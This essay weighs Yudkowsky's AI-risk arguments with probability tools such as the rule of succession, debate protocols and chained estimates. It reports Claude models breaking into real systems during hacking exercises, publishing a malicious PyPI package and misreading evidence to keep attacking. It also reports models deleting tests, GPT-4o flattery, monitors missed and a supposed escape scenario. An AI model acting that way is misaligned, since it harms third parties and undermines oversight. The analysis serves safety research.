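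Evidence from outside mathematics is more mixed. In August 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, looked at whether discovery had sped up in several fields. The number of known software vulnerabilities was growing quickly, but the number known to have been exploited by attackers was growing significantly more slowly. So a big increase in discoveries had not yet led to an equally big increase in their use. When asked a similar question about the October results, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) said in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical uses, but had no doubt that some would follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas.

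These results should change the mind of anyone who expected AI to stall at the human level. They do little to settle the dispute between Yudkowsky and his best-informed critics, who already agreed in 2022 that it would not. Christiano wrote that AI systems would ultimately be "wildly superhuman" and would probably meet no strong technological hurdles near the human level. One member of the DeepMind team agreed with point 1 but not with the implication that progress would be discontinuous. Since both sides predicted results like these, the likelihood ratio between their views is close to 1.

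A credence of 99% seems reasonable for point 1's claim about ability. The claim about learning speed is less certain, because today's models learn from far more text than anyone could read, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. For the conclusion to hold, AI must surpass people at the tasks that bring power, many of which can't be judged automatically. A credence of 95% that this will happen by 2070 seems about right.

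### Point 16: training on an objective does not reliably instill it

AI developers train a model by adjusting it to do better on a numerical score. Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence that a model trained this way won't keep pursuing the score in new conditions. Natural selection favored whatever led to more descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. In MIRI's edition of the list, he calls human evolution "the only case we know about" in which such a process produced general intelligence.

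Christiano accepts that training an AI to maximize a reward does not generally make it want to maximize that reward. But he thinks animal breeding is a better comparison than evolution, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely have stayed that way across the current range of human behavior, though breeding might fail for minds far beyond that range. One of the DeepMind researchers strongly agreed that good goals don't arise automatically, but argued that training on most objectives does move a system closer to them.

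Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, made the objection more generally in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Shah said there was "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems end up with catastrophically different goals by default, but found the arguments suggestive enough to make that outcome plausible and to justify a lot of work to prevent it.

The same question is central to the dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to the general public. A philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and estimated a 2.6% chance of extinction or something similar from misaligned AI. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, wrote a long reply. The estimate has five stages, each with a chance that things turn out well:

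- Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents: 10%.
- Ordinary training is enough to avoid catastrophic misalignment: 70%.
- If it isn't, better alignment methods work: 70%.
- If they don't, people notice a near miss and shut the systems down: 60%.
- If they don't do that either, the AI is unable to defeat humanity: 20%.

Catastrophe needs all five to fail, and 90% × 30% × 30% × 40% × 80% is 2.6%. Changing one chance of failure multiplies the total by the ratio of the new chance to the old one. Someone who thinks ordinary training has only a 35% chance of being enough raises that factor from 30% to 65%, and the total to 5.6%. If they also give better methods a 35% chance of working, the total is 12%. Being certain that somebody will build superintelligence raises the original total only from 2.6% to 2.9%. A reader of this exchange should therefore pay most attention to the argument about training.

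Bentham's Bulldog argued that the models built so far are nice and friendly, and that the book relied on the comparison with evolution without addressing the differences. Harms replied with a list of chatbots that had behaved badly, including GPT-4o, which began flattering users after OpenAI trained it on human approval. Bentham's Bulldog then conceded that "nice" described the earlier models less well than "not agentic", meaning that they did little on their own. Much of Harms's reply was about one training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and he later conceded that Bentham's Bulldog may have been using that term for ordinary alignment methods in general.

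GPT-4o is weak evidence for point 16. Its training rewarded approval and the model learned to seek it, so the objective was bad but the training instilled it fairly well. Harms's main argument has the same limitation. He says that if slaveholders had trained an AI on their own feedback, it would have learned to defend slavery. That is a good reason to worry about what people choose to reward, but point 16 is the claim that training would fail to instill even a well-chosen objective.

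Testing that claim requires seeing how models behave in conditions their training did not cover. Anthropic described four such cases in September 2026. Its Claude models were doing hacking exercises in which they had to find hidden information on a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access, and they broke into real systems.

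In the worst case, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't.

Anthropic's researchers then reran the models from particular moments in the transcripts, changing the evidence they saw. With stronger hints that the internet was real, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it carried on in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped during the original incident when it realized its target was real, but in most of the reruns it kept attacking. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way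 justified continuing, and that they were reckless in pursuing their tasks.

All of this supports point 16, since Anthropic had trained these models to avoid causing harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after testers at the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access, so the accidental connection was not the only cause of such behavior.

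Other findings count against the more alarming interpretation. In the four incidents, the models pursued only the exercise they had been given, and they never worked with other AI agents or tried to hide what they had done. In unfamiliar conditions, they persisted with the task but lost their restraint. That is dangerous, but it is very different from an AI having strange goals of its own. A third model, Claude Opus 4.7, had attacked a company it recognized as real, but it did so much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

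Training also seems able to reduce the problem. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about this comparison because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that they were in a simulation, and this time they were right. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test not included in the training. A commenter on lc's post described a similar improvement in programming, saying that earlier models more often deleted the tests their code was supposed to pass.

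Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Most of those transcripts would never have put a model in a comparable situation, so the results don't give a failure rate of four in 481 million.

Point 16, as written, deserves a credence of about 95%. But the conclusion depends on a stronger claim, that methods like today's would leave very capable AIs with goals that give them reason to take power from people. The incidents show that good behavior can fail to carry over, but they don't involve goals of that kind. For that claim, a credence of about 50% seems fair, though 30% or 70% would be hard to fault.

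### Point 3: alignment must work on the first critical try

In point 3, Yudkowsky defines a dangerous level of intelligence as one at which an unaligned AI would kill everyone, leaving nobody to try again. A member of the DeepMind team observed that if "dangerous" means that failure leads to extinction, the point is true by definition.

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky often confuses this claim with a different one, that people cannot learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before the critical try. Christiano accepts that there will be a critical try, but expects people to learn a lot beforehand. But Yudkowsky does say in point 3 that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand from less powerful systems". He thinks this won't be enough because, as he argues in points 12 to 14, some of the worst problems will appear only in systems that are already dangerous.

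Point 13 uses the example of deception, in which an AI might behave well in order to mislead the people training it. If deception appears about midway through the problems of very intelligent systems, about half of those problems will first appear after the AI has become deceptive. Christiano replies that researchers can create and study deceptive behavior in weaker systems. He says that if they solve it, they can go on to study the later problems, and if they fail, the later problems make no difference because everyone dies anyway.

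The disagreement had hardly changed by 2026. lc argues that methods only need to work from each model to the next, not all the way from GPT-3 to GPT-5.4, and that the steps have been gradual. A commenter replied that danger can rise suddenly even when ability grows gradually. Several models in a row might look harmless, and then a slightly better one might be able to fake its test results, tamper with the training of its successors and escape.

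People can't observe most of this. If a new model causes no disaster, lc may be right, or the critical try may not have happened yet. If the critical try fails, nobody will be around to record the result. But people can observe whether pre-release tests predict a model's later serious failures, and whether developers manage to fix those failures.

The 2026 incidents provide some evidence on both. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment of this severity, because nobody had tested an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope. One type of monitor would have missed the PyPI case even afterwards, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. But Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behavior when the company tested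 them on it. Anthropic also added tests for these situations. Christiano expected this kind of learning from failure, though these were failures that people survived.

This should only slightly change a reader's mind about the claim that lessons from weaker systems will not be enough for the critical try. Suppose surprises like these were 80% likely if the claim is true and 50% likely if it is false, since even a healthy field gets surprises. Suppose also that fixes like Anthropic's were 70% likely if the claim is true and 90% likely if it is false, whatever surprises came first. The likelihood ratios are 1.6 and 0.78, which multiply to about 1.25, so a reader who started at 50% would end up at about 55%. These inputs are guesses, but no reasonable choice would bring the reader close to certainty.

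The incidents provide a little more evidence about the fourth stage in the Bentham's Bulldog estimate, the 60% chance that people would notice a near miss and shut the systems down. Anthropic found three of the incidents only by searching old transcripts, and it missed the fourth, from January 2026, until August. It responded by improving its tests, monitoring and security, hiring METR to investigate, and repeating its support for a coordinated slowdown, but nobody shut down AI development. This shows that a near miss can go unnoticed for months, and that a company's first response may be to fix the particular problem and continue. It doesn't refute the 60%, because Bentham's Bulldog had something much more sinister in mind than these incidents.

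About 95% seems right for point 3 as written, with the remaining doubt mostly about whether a failure at that level would be irreversible. For the stronger claim that earlier lessons won't be enough, it is reasonable to stop at the 55% above, since more reading is unlikely to change it much. That estimate should fall if developers correctly predict the serious failures before release for several generations of models, and rise if they keep discovering them afterwards.

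## What the checked points say about the unchecked ones

Random checks give a reader evidence about the author as well as the points checked. If most of those points hold up, the author is probably careful, so the skipped points are more likely to be sound too. A reader can estimate how likely with the rule of succession. Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced it in the 18th century to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has always risen before.

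### Eight checks and 35 skipped points

Suppose a reader picks eight of Yudkowsky's 43 points at random, and seven hold up. Let p be Yudkowsky's reliability, the chance that any one of his points is sound. The reader starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

An author with reliability p would get exactly seven out of eight right with a probability of 8p^7(1 − p). After the checks, the reader's confidence in each value of p is therefore proportional to p^7(1 − p). The area under that curve is 1/8 − 1/9, or 1/72, so multiplying the curve by 72 makes the probabilities add up to 1. The chance that a particular unchecked point is sound is the average value of p:

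72 × (1/9 − 1/10) = 72/90 = 80%

The reader should expect about 28 of the 35 unchecked points to be sound. A shortcut to the same answer is to add one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to the results, which turns seven out of eight into eight out of ten.

Now suppose the conclusion needs five particular unchecked points to be sound. Multiplying 80% by itself five times gives 33%, but the right answer is the average value of p^5:

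72 × (1/13 − 1/14) = 72/182, or about 40%

Taking the five points one at a time shows where the difference comes from. The first has an 80% chance of being sound. If it is, the author's record improves to eight out of nine, so the second has a chance of 9/11, or 82%. If each point in turn is sound, the chances for the remaining three are 83%, 85% and 86%. Multiplying these five chances gives a 40% chance that all five points are sound. Using 80% for every point would be correct if the reader knew that the author's reliability was exactly 80%. But there is a 90% chance that it lies between 57% and 96%, and all five points share the same unknown value. The relative error grows with the number of points. The chance that all 35 are sound is 3.8%, while using 80% for every point gives 0.04%.

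The same formula shows how much one error lowers the reader's confidence. If all eight checks had passed, the reader would expect 90% of the other points to be sound, with a 64% chance that five particular ones were all sound. A single failure lowers those figures to 80% and 40%. So an error still matters even though Yudkowsky admits that some of his analysis is mistaken, but after one error in eight the reader would still expect most of the other points to be sound.

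Few readers will manage eight random checks. Three passes out of three also give 80%, and two out of two give 75%, so a reader with time for only two or three checks can't get above 80% with this method, however good the author is.

### Starting from distrust

Using a uniform prior means assuming that half of an unknown author's points will be sound, which may be too generous or too harsh. A reader with more experience of such arguments can replace the one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure with other numbers. For example, someone who remembers ten similar claims, of which only two held up, would start with two passes and eight failures.

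| Imaginary checks before starting | Expected share sound at first | After seven of eight pass | Five unchecked points all sound | Result of simply multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pass, 1 failure (uniform) | 50% | 80% | 40% | 33% |
| 2 passes, 8 failures (skeptical) | 20% | 50% | 5% | 3% |
| 9 passes, 1 failure (trusting) | 90% | 89% | 59% | 55% |

After the same eight checks, the skeptic and the trusting reader still disagree widely, particularly about the five points together. More checks would narrow the gap, but slowly. Even after 80 checks with 70 passes, which is more checks than the list's 43 points allow, the skeptic would be at 80% and a reader with the uniform prior at 87%. So two readers who disagree about how far to trust writers on AI risk can both reason correctly about the same sample and still disagree. The author's record on past forecasts may help settle which prior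 is reasonable.

Laplace warned against relying on the rule when one knows more. He thought that for someone who understood what regulates days and seasons, the sunrise was far more certain than his formula implied. Similarly, a reader who partly understands an unchecked point should use that understanding, and apply the 80% only to points they don't understand at all.

### When the sample misleads

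The calculation wrongly treats the points as interchangeable. Suppose that 20 of the 43 are easy to check and each 95% likely to be sound, while the other 23 are hard to check and each 60% likely to be sound. A reader who checks eight easy points will probably see seven or eight pass and expect 80% or 90% of the rest to be sound. On average, only 72% of the rest would be sound, and only 60% of the hard points, which may be the ones the conclusion depends on.

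Choosing points at random prevents a bias toward easy ones only if the reader finishes every check. Somebody who draws point 23, finds the mathematics of shutting down an AI too difficult, and draws again is favoring easy points. It is better to record the check as unresolved and calculate the result twice, counting unresolved points first as failures and then as passes. If five points hold, one fails and two are unresolved, the expected share of sound points lies between 60% and 80%.

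The reader also needs to judge the checked points by the same standard that the prediction about the unchecked ones uses. Points 1, 3 and 16 all passed easily as written, but the conclusion depends on stronger versions of them, and from the credences above we would expect only about two of those three to be true. A reader who passes randomly chosen points because they are literally true will overestimate how often the unchecked ones support the conclusion.

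Selection by other people can mislead readers more than selection by difficulty. Suppose eight of the 43 points are unsound, and a good critic finds and publishes all eight. A reader who mistakes them for a random sample will see eight failures out of eight and expect only 10% of the other points to be sound, when all of them are. An author can mislead readers in the opposite direction. If only eight points were sound and the author told readers to start with those, readers who made the same mistake would expect 90% of the rest to be sound, when none were.

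How informative a result is depends on who chose the point. If the author picked it as his strongest, a pass means little, but a failure is alarming because the rest are probably weaker. If a critic picked it as the weakest, a failure is expected and a pass is impressive. The DeepMind team's objections to point 6 suggest that Yudkowsky didn't put his strongest points first. Even so, stopping after the first ten would be a mistake, since most of the technical argument comes later.

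### One slip or a shared mistake

When a point fails, the reader should find out why before adding it to the count. If Yudkowsky had misstated how long AlphaZero trained, the correction would affect one sentence of point 1 and slightly lower the reader's opinion of his care with facts. But if the comparison between AI training and human evolution is misleading, point 16 loses its main evidence, and so does any other point that relies on it. The reader should then recheck the points that passed, in case any did so only because the reader had accepted the comparison too.

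Suppose that ten of the 43 points share an assumption. A random sample of eight has a 90% chance of including at least one of them, so the reader will probably encounter the assumption. The reader needs to check the assumption itself as well as whether the point follows from it, because all ten points could follow from a false assumption. Checking the assumption gives the reader evidence about all ten. For the same reason, seven points that pass but depend on the same untested assumption are much weaker evidence than seven unrelated points that pass.

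Mistakes of this kind also change what the 80% means. If errors are isolated, it means that about seven of the 35 unchecked points are wrong. If errors come from a shared assumption, it could mean a good chance that nearly all the points are sound and a smaller chance that a large block is wrong. The expected number of errors is the same, but a conclusion that needs many of the points is safer when errors come from a shared assumption, while one that needs only a few points from different parts of the list may be safer when errors are isolated.

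### Why a careful author still expects errors

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson 1965) describes an imaginary writer who believes every statement in his new book. Readers found mistakes in his earlier books, so he also believes that the new one contains at least one. Each belief seems rational, but they can't all be true. Makinson's real example is a 1952 textbook on the foundations of mathematics, whose author took responsibility for the "errors and shortcomings to be found herein".

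Makinson tentatively suggested that each of the writer's beliefs can be rational even though the whole set is not. He found it unwelcome that the writer would then have to change his beliefs to have a rational set. The problem is much less troubling if we treat beliefs as degrees of confidence. If each of 43 independent claims is 98% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 42%. The writer can therefore be confident of each claim and still think he has probably made a mistake somewhere, without contradicting himself.

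If the claims were either all true or all false, the chance that every one is true would be 98% instead of 42%, although the expected number of false claims is 0.86 in both cases. So even a reader who has the right credence for each of an author's claims can't tell from those credences alone how far to trust a conclusion that needs them all.

### What an ideal reasoner would learn from a track record

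There is a mathematical result about when checking some of a source's statements justifies trusting the rest. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes an idealized reasoner, called a logical inductor, that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day. These probabilities work like prices in a betting market, where a share in a statement costs its current probability in dollars and is worth $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner must set prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast method can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

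Suppose a fast computer program writes out an endless sequence of statements, one each day, all of them provable, though the proofs may be extremely long. The theorem for this case shows that the probability the reasoner gives each day's new statement approaches 100%, even if the proof won't arrive for years. If the price of the new statement kept falling below 95 cents, for example, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof and collect at least five cents. Repeating this forever would produce unlimited profits, which the market does not allow. *Logical Induction* illustrates this with G. H. Hardy, who comes to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough of the earlier ones, even though proving the later ones is far beyond him.

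A list of arguments usually contains some errors, so a related theorem fits the reader's situation better. If a fixed share of the statements is true, and no fast method can pick out a group with a higher or lower share of true ones, the reasoner's probability for each new statement approaches that share. For example, the reasoner learns to give a 10% chance to each claim that some distant digit of pi is a 7. This resembles the rule of succession after a very long series of checks. When true and false statements come in unpredictable clusters, as they might if an author based several points on one mistaken assumption, the reasoner's probabilities can look badly wrong for long periods.

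Yudkowsky is only loosely like the program in these theorems. The program follows one rule forever, whereas his points range from Go to biochemistry to the state of a research field, and a person can be reliable on one of these subjects and unreliable on another. Hardy could prove some of Ramanujan's results, but nobody can yet prove or disprove many claims about future AI, so readers lack the feedback that corrects the ideal reasoner. The theorems also hold only in the limit and don't guarantee how many statements it takes, and a reader has at most 43. They support the general idea of trusting a source that keeps being right, but don't show that seven passes are enough.

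### When the author chooses what the reader checks

Authors often tell busy readers which argument to look at. Ignoring the suggestion is not always best, even if the reader suspects a trick. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), the economists Glazer and Rubinstein studied a speaker who knows two facts relevant to a request and a listener who has time to verify only one. The speaker wants the request granted whatever the facts are, while the listener wants to grant it only when the facts justify it.

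In one version, an employer is deciding whether to hire a worker who has had two previous jobs, but can interview only one of the previous employers. The worker's performance in each job has a score from 0 to 1, with every pair of scores equally likely, and the worker deserves the new job if the average is at least 1/2. The table compares four rules the employer could follow.

| Rule | Chance of a mistake |
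|---|---|
| Always check the first job, and hire if the score is at least 1/2 | 25% |
| Ask for both scores, check one at random, and hire if the claimed average is high enough and the checked score is as claimed | 25% |
| Let the worker choose which job to check, and hire if the score is at least 1/2 | 25% |
| Let the worker choose, and hire if the score is at least 2/3 | 17% |

Letting the worker choose which job the employer checks helps only if the employer also requires a higher score. The worker will choose the better job, so a score of 1/2 there is no longer impressive. If the employer requires 2/3, he still turns down a deserving worker who scored 0.6 in both jobs and hires an undeserving one who scored 0.7 and 0.1. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that no rule can have an error rate below 1/6, or about 17%, which this rule achieves.

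Some error is unavoidable because a weak candidate can imitate a strong one. Suppose an employer should hire only workers who did well in both of two past jobs, but can check only one job. A worker who did well only in the first can claim to have done well in both and hope the employer checks the first. Now consider three workers, one who did well in both jobs, one who did well only in the first and one who did well only in the second. Whatever the employer does, the chances of misjudging each of them add up to at least 100%.

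Random checks work better when the conclusion depends on how the facts fit together. Suppose a lawyer claims that two witnesses gave different accounts, and the judge can question only one of them. Each witness could have given any of ten accounts, with every pair equally likely. Hearing one account alone doesn't help the judge work out whether the two differ. The judge should ask the lawyer to state both accounts and then check one at random. If the accounts are the same, the lawyer has to lie about one of them, and the judge will catch the lie half the time. The judge then has a 5% chance of making a mistake, compared with 9% under the best rule without randomness.

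Randomness can also help with simpler requests once there are more than two facts. Suppose there are three facts, each equally likely to be good or bad, and the listener should grant the request if at least two are good. The listener does best by asking the speaker to name two good facts and tossing a coin to decide which one to check. This gives a 19% chance of a mistake, compared with 25% for the best rule without a coin.

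A reader can check both an author's favorite point and a point drawn at random, but should hold the favorite to a higher standard. When the conclusion depends on several claims all being true, the reader can ask the author to commit to all of them, then check one at random. The model assumes that the speaker knows the truth and that a check always reveals it. A sincere author may be wrong about which points are strong, and the reader may misjudge the one they check, so the model's exact figures don't apply in practice.

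### Letting two opponents find the decisive step

A reader who can't check a whole argument might judge it better by watching two experts debate it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed using this method to supervise AI systems too capable for humans to check directly. Two AIs would debate the answer to a question in front of a human judge, and each would be rewarded for winning.

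*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a piece of software. One AI writes the change, and another claims that a particular function gives a wrong result. The first traces the calculation and defends it. The second objects to one step, which calls other software, and the dispute narrows to which version of that software is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

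If a critic who could find any error attacks what looks like the weakest step, and the step holds, the judge has good reason to trust the steps nobody checked. This seems to reverse the warning about critics who choose the weakest point. The 2018 theory depended on debaters with unlimited computing power. The honest side would always find the flaw in a false argument, so a judge able to do only modest work could reach the right answer to enormously complicated questions.

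Real debaters can't always do that. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both sides knew that the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step was at fault. The honest debater could say only that each step had a small chance of being false, and a dishonest debater could say the same about an honest but complicated argument.

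For example, a quick test can show that a large number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater can still argue that the number is prime because it has no factors below a certain size and none above it. At least one of these two claims is false, but finding out which would be a big step towards factoring the number, which is much harder than running the test. The debater can keep splitting each claim into claims about smaller ranges, and nearly every one the judge checks will be true.

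Checking more steps helps little. Suppose an argument needs all of its 1,000 steps and exactly one is false. Twenty random checks will miss the false step 98% of the time, while a sound argument would pass 100% of the time. The likelihood ratio in favor of the sound argument is therefore only 1.02, so the reader learns almost nothing. By the rule of succession, a reader who starts with a uniform prior and sees 20 passes out of 20 should think that any particular unchecked step is 95% likely to be sound, but that there is only a 2% chance that all 980 are.

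Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument in this way only if it is small enough for the search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few. Yudkowsky's list is fairly small if we count only its numbered points. Eight random checks have a 19% chance of including the bad point if there is only one, and a 66% chance of including at least one if there are five. But each point contains further steps, and the reader may not see them all.

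An author can also produce an obfuscated argument by accident. The debaters in the experiments built theirs by repeatedly adding a claim that would probably be true if their answer was right and had about a 50% chance of being true if their answer was wrong. A debater can do this without knowing which claim is false, so a sincere writer who keeps adding plausible premises could produce the same kind of argument.

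On the other hand, an expert who is right may be unable to write a short, checkable case. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts often rely on concepts and intuitions that come from experience, and that explaining these in terms a layperson can verify takes a much longer argument. So a long, disorganized list doesn't necessarily mean that the expert's reasoning is disorganized.

Yudkowsky's list doesn't present the worst version of this problem, because critics such as Christiano can say where they think it goes wrong. But they can't prove their objections to everyone's satisfaction, so a reader usually knows which step to look at but is unsure who is right.

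### Putting the burden on the person making the argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate for arguments whose flaws nobody can find. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. The prover then picks one to pursue and must say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The process repeats until a human can judge the remaining claim directly. The prover earns points for being right about the direction of the estimator's errors, and more points for larger errors.

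The estimator can do well without finding the false claim. Suppose the prover offers ten claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points, and the prover earns little. If the prover hides the error again in the next round, the estimate will be off by about one point.

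An honest prover needs an argument that still holds despite such doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability and measure it with a number, ρ. If each smaller claim has at most a small chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρ times as large. In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the question is whether a majority did. A quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority is overturned is therefore at most 4%.

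A conclusion that needs every claim is much less stable. With 43 necessary claims, ρ is 43, and a 1% doubt about each could add up to a 43% doubt about the conclusion. Carlsmith's chain has a ρ of 6. As a quick test before checking anything, a reader can ask how much a small doubt about every step, with no particular error in mind, would weaken the conclusion.

The main theorem guarantees an honest prover a minimum average score against any estimator, provided the prover knows the answer to every smaller claim and has a stable way of dividing up the argument. It also shows that for any prover, honest or not, some estimator limits the prover's score according to how often its original answers are correct. This limit protects against false arguments even without stability. Together, the two results mean that when training succeeds, the prover answers almost all questions correctly.

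These guarantees are about averages over many questions, so the judge can still get a particular debate wrong. The proven limit on how much computing the estimator needs also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each step. For ten claims that factor is about a billion, so each step can have only a few claims. The method is still theoretical, and whether it works with real AI systems is an open question. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three of the coauthors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision uses the corrected definition.

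Some true arguments have no stable form, and an honest prover who uses them will lose even if both sides know that the conclusion is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because, when training an AI, rejecting a good argument is safer than accepting a bad one. But rejecting a good argument may be the more dangerous mistake for someone reading arguments about catastrophe. A reader who rejects an unstable argument that the world is in danger has one less reason to worry, but no new evidence that the world is safe.

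## Combining points that must all be true

If a conclusion needs several premises and nothing else, its probability is the probability that all of them are true together. The chain rule gives that number. For three premises A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

A fourth premise would add a factor for its probability given that A, B and C are true, and each further premise would add another factor in the same way. The rule is a theorem of probability, so it holds however the premises are related. The order of the premises doesn't affect the answer, but some orders are easier to think about. Carlsmith's six premises roughly follow the order in which the events would happen, so a reader can imagine how each stage would lead to the next.

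Readers can easily forget the word "given". To judge Carlsmith's premise 5, a reader has to picture a world where power-seeking AI has already caused $1 trillion of damage. A reader who pictures today's world instead is estimating a different probability, and multiplying it by the others gives a meaningless result.

### Hard worlds and easy worlds

Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of six premises is 90% likely to be true. If it is easy, each is 30% likely. Nothing else connects the premises. A reader who doesn't know which is the case should give each premise, taken alone, a probability of 60%. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 4.7%.

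The right answer is much higher. The probability that all six are true is 0.9^6, or 53.1%, in the hard world and 0.3^6, or 0.07%, in the easy world. The average is 26.6%.

The chain rule gives the same answer if the reader updates after each premise. The first premise has a probability of 60%. If it is true, the probability of the hard world rises from 50% to 75%. The second premise then has a probability of 75% × 90% + 25% × 30%, which is 75%. The remaining four premises have probabilities of 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%, each assuming the earlier ones are true, and the product of all six is 26.6%. The last premise is 60% likely on its own but 90% likely if the other five are true.

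Ignoring a connection can also make the product too high. Suppose the hard world makes three of the premises 90% likely and the other three 30% likely, and the easy world does the reverse. Each premise is still 60% likely on its own, but the chance that all six are true is only 2.0% in either world. The same fact can make one premise about AI more likely and another less likely. If safe systems are obviously hard to build, Carlsmith's premise 3 is more likely, but companies and governments may also be more careful about releasing unsafe ones, which makes premise 4 less likely. So there is no standard amount by which to raise a product.

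### Trump's six stages of doom

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, from the early campaign to the convention. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each stage, which made his overall chance about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Two more at 50% would have left him with a 25% chance, but bettors on prediction markets put it at 74%.

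That month Yudkowsky used the forecast as his main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a Facebook post. The fallacy, as he describes it, is to list the stages leading to an outcome, give each a probability, multiply them, and arrive at a misleadingly small number. He makes three criticisms of people who do this.

Yudkowsky considers the most important mistake to be multiplying unconditional probabilities. Silver, for example, probably imagined the weak candidate he saw in 2015 trying to collect delegates in the spring, when he should have imagined a candidate who had already won in the winter. Yudkowsky adds that knowing to use conditional probabilities is not enough, because people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they live through one.

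Another criticism is that people overlook alternatives. If there is more than one way to reach a stage, the outcome can happen even if some points on the list are false. Yudkowsky didn't think this mattered much in Silver's case.

The last criticism is that people avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who never assigns a stage more than 80% will give any ten-stage event a probability of at most 11%, even if it is nearly certain. A forecaster in March 2016 would have needed about 90% for the delegates and 80% for the convention to match the markets, and Yudkowsky observes that these numbers would have sounded overconfident. A skeptic who wants a low answer is also tempted to add stages.

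A simple model shows how much of Silver's result the failure to update could explain. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, who would pass each stage with 90% probability, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, who would pass each with 40% probability. His overall chance of passing any one stage, taken alone, is then 50%, as in Silver's list. But his chance of passing all six is 11%, about seven times the product of the six separate probabilities. Once he has passed four, his chance of passing the last two is 72%, close to the markets' estimate. So Silver could have been right about every stage in isolation, and right that Trump would probably lose, but far too confident that he would.

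I chose those inputs to fit, of course, and other explanations fit too.

The bettors knew how large Trump's wins were and which rivals had dropped out, as well as that he had passed four stages. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reported that Silver later wrote that his site had "basically got the Republican race wrong". The Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose – or just data pundits?* attributed the failure to analysts who had not kept their biases out of the analysis. A biased analyst could have reached 2% without listing any stages.

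### In defense of multiplying

Since the chain rule is a theorem, a product of stage probabilities can be wrong only if the probabilities are wrong or the outcome didn't need every stage. The name "multiple-stage fallacy" obscures this, and several commenters on Yudkowsky's post complained that it lets critics dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it.

Good forecasters also break hard questions into manageable parts. Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future* describes this as a major part of forecasting that can keep biases in check when people do it well. A commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters there did it "all the time".

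Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman on cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that someone will revive them. Yudkowsky called it an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained. His figure for the cryonics company going out of business, for example, was the chance of that happening without a wider collapse of society. He saw only one plausible route to revival, so he had no important alternatives to add. His first version did have too many categories for "other" failures, which added up to a 75% chance of failure, but he had fixed that in a later version. He also wasn't looking for a low answer, since he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided before building the model how high the probability would have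 to be for him to sign up.

Kaufman conceded that it is hard to imagine having seen several surprising things happen, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how this difficulty might have affected Kaufman's model. Kaufman gave about a 3% chance that getting and staying frozen would go well. If it did, one likely explanation would be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would improve the odds at almost every later stage. Adjusting properly for earlier successes is a daunting amount of work with about 30 stages, but more manageable with six.

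Kaufman pointed to businesses that successfully use the method to estimate what share of people will complete a series of steps, such as visiting a website, signing up and paying. They estimate each step and multiply, which he says works much better than guessing the total. But a business's figures are automatically conditional because it can measure each step among the people who completed the previous one, and nobody can measure Carlsmith's premises that way.

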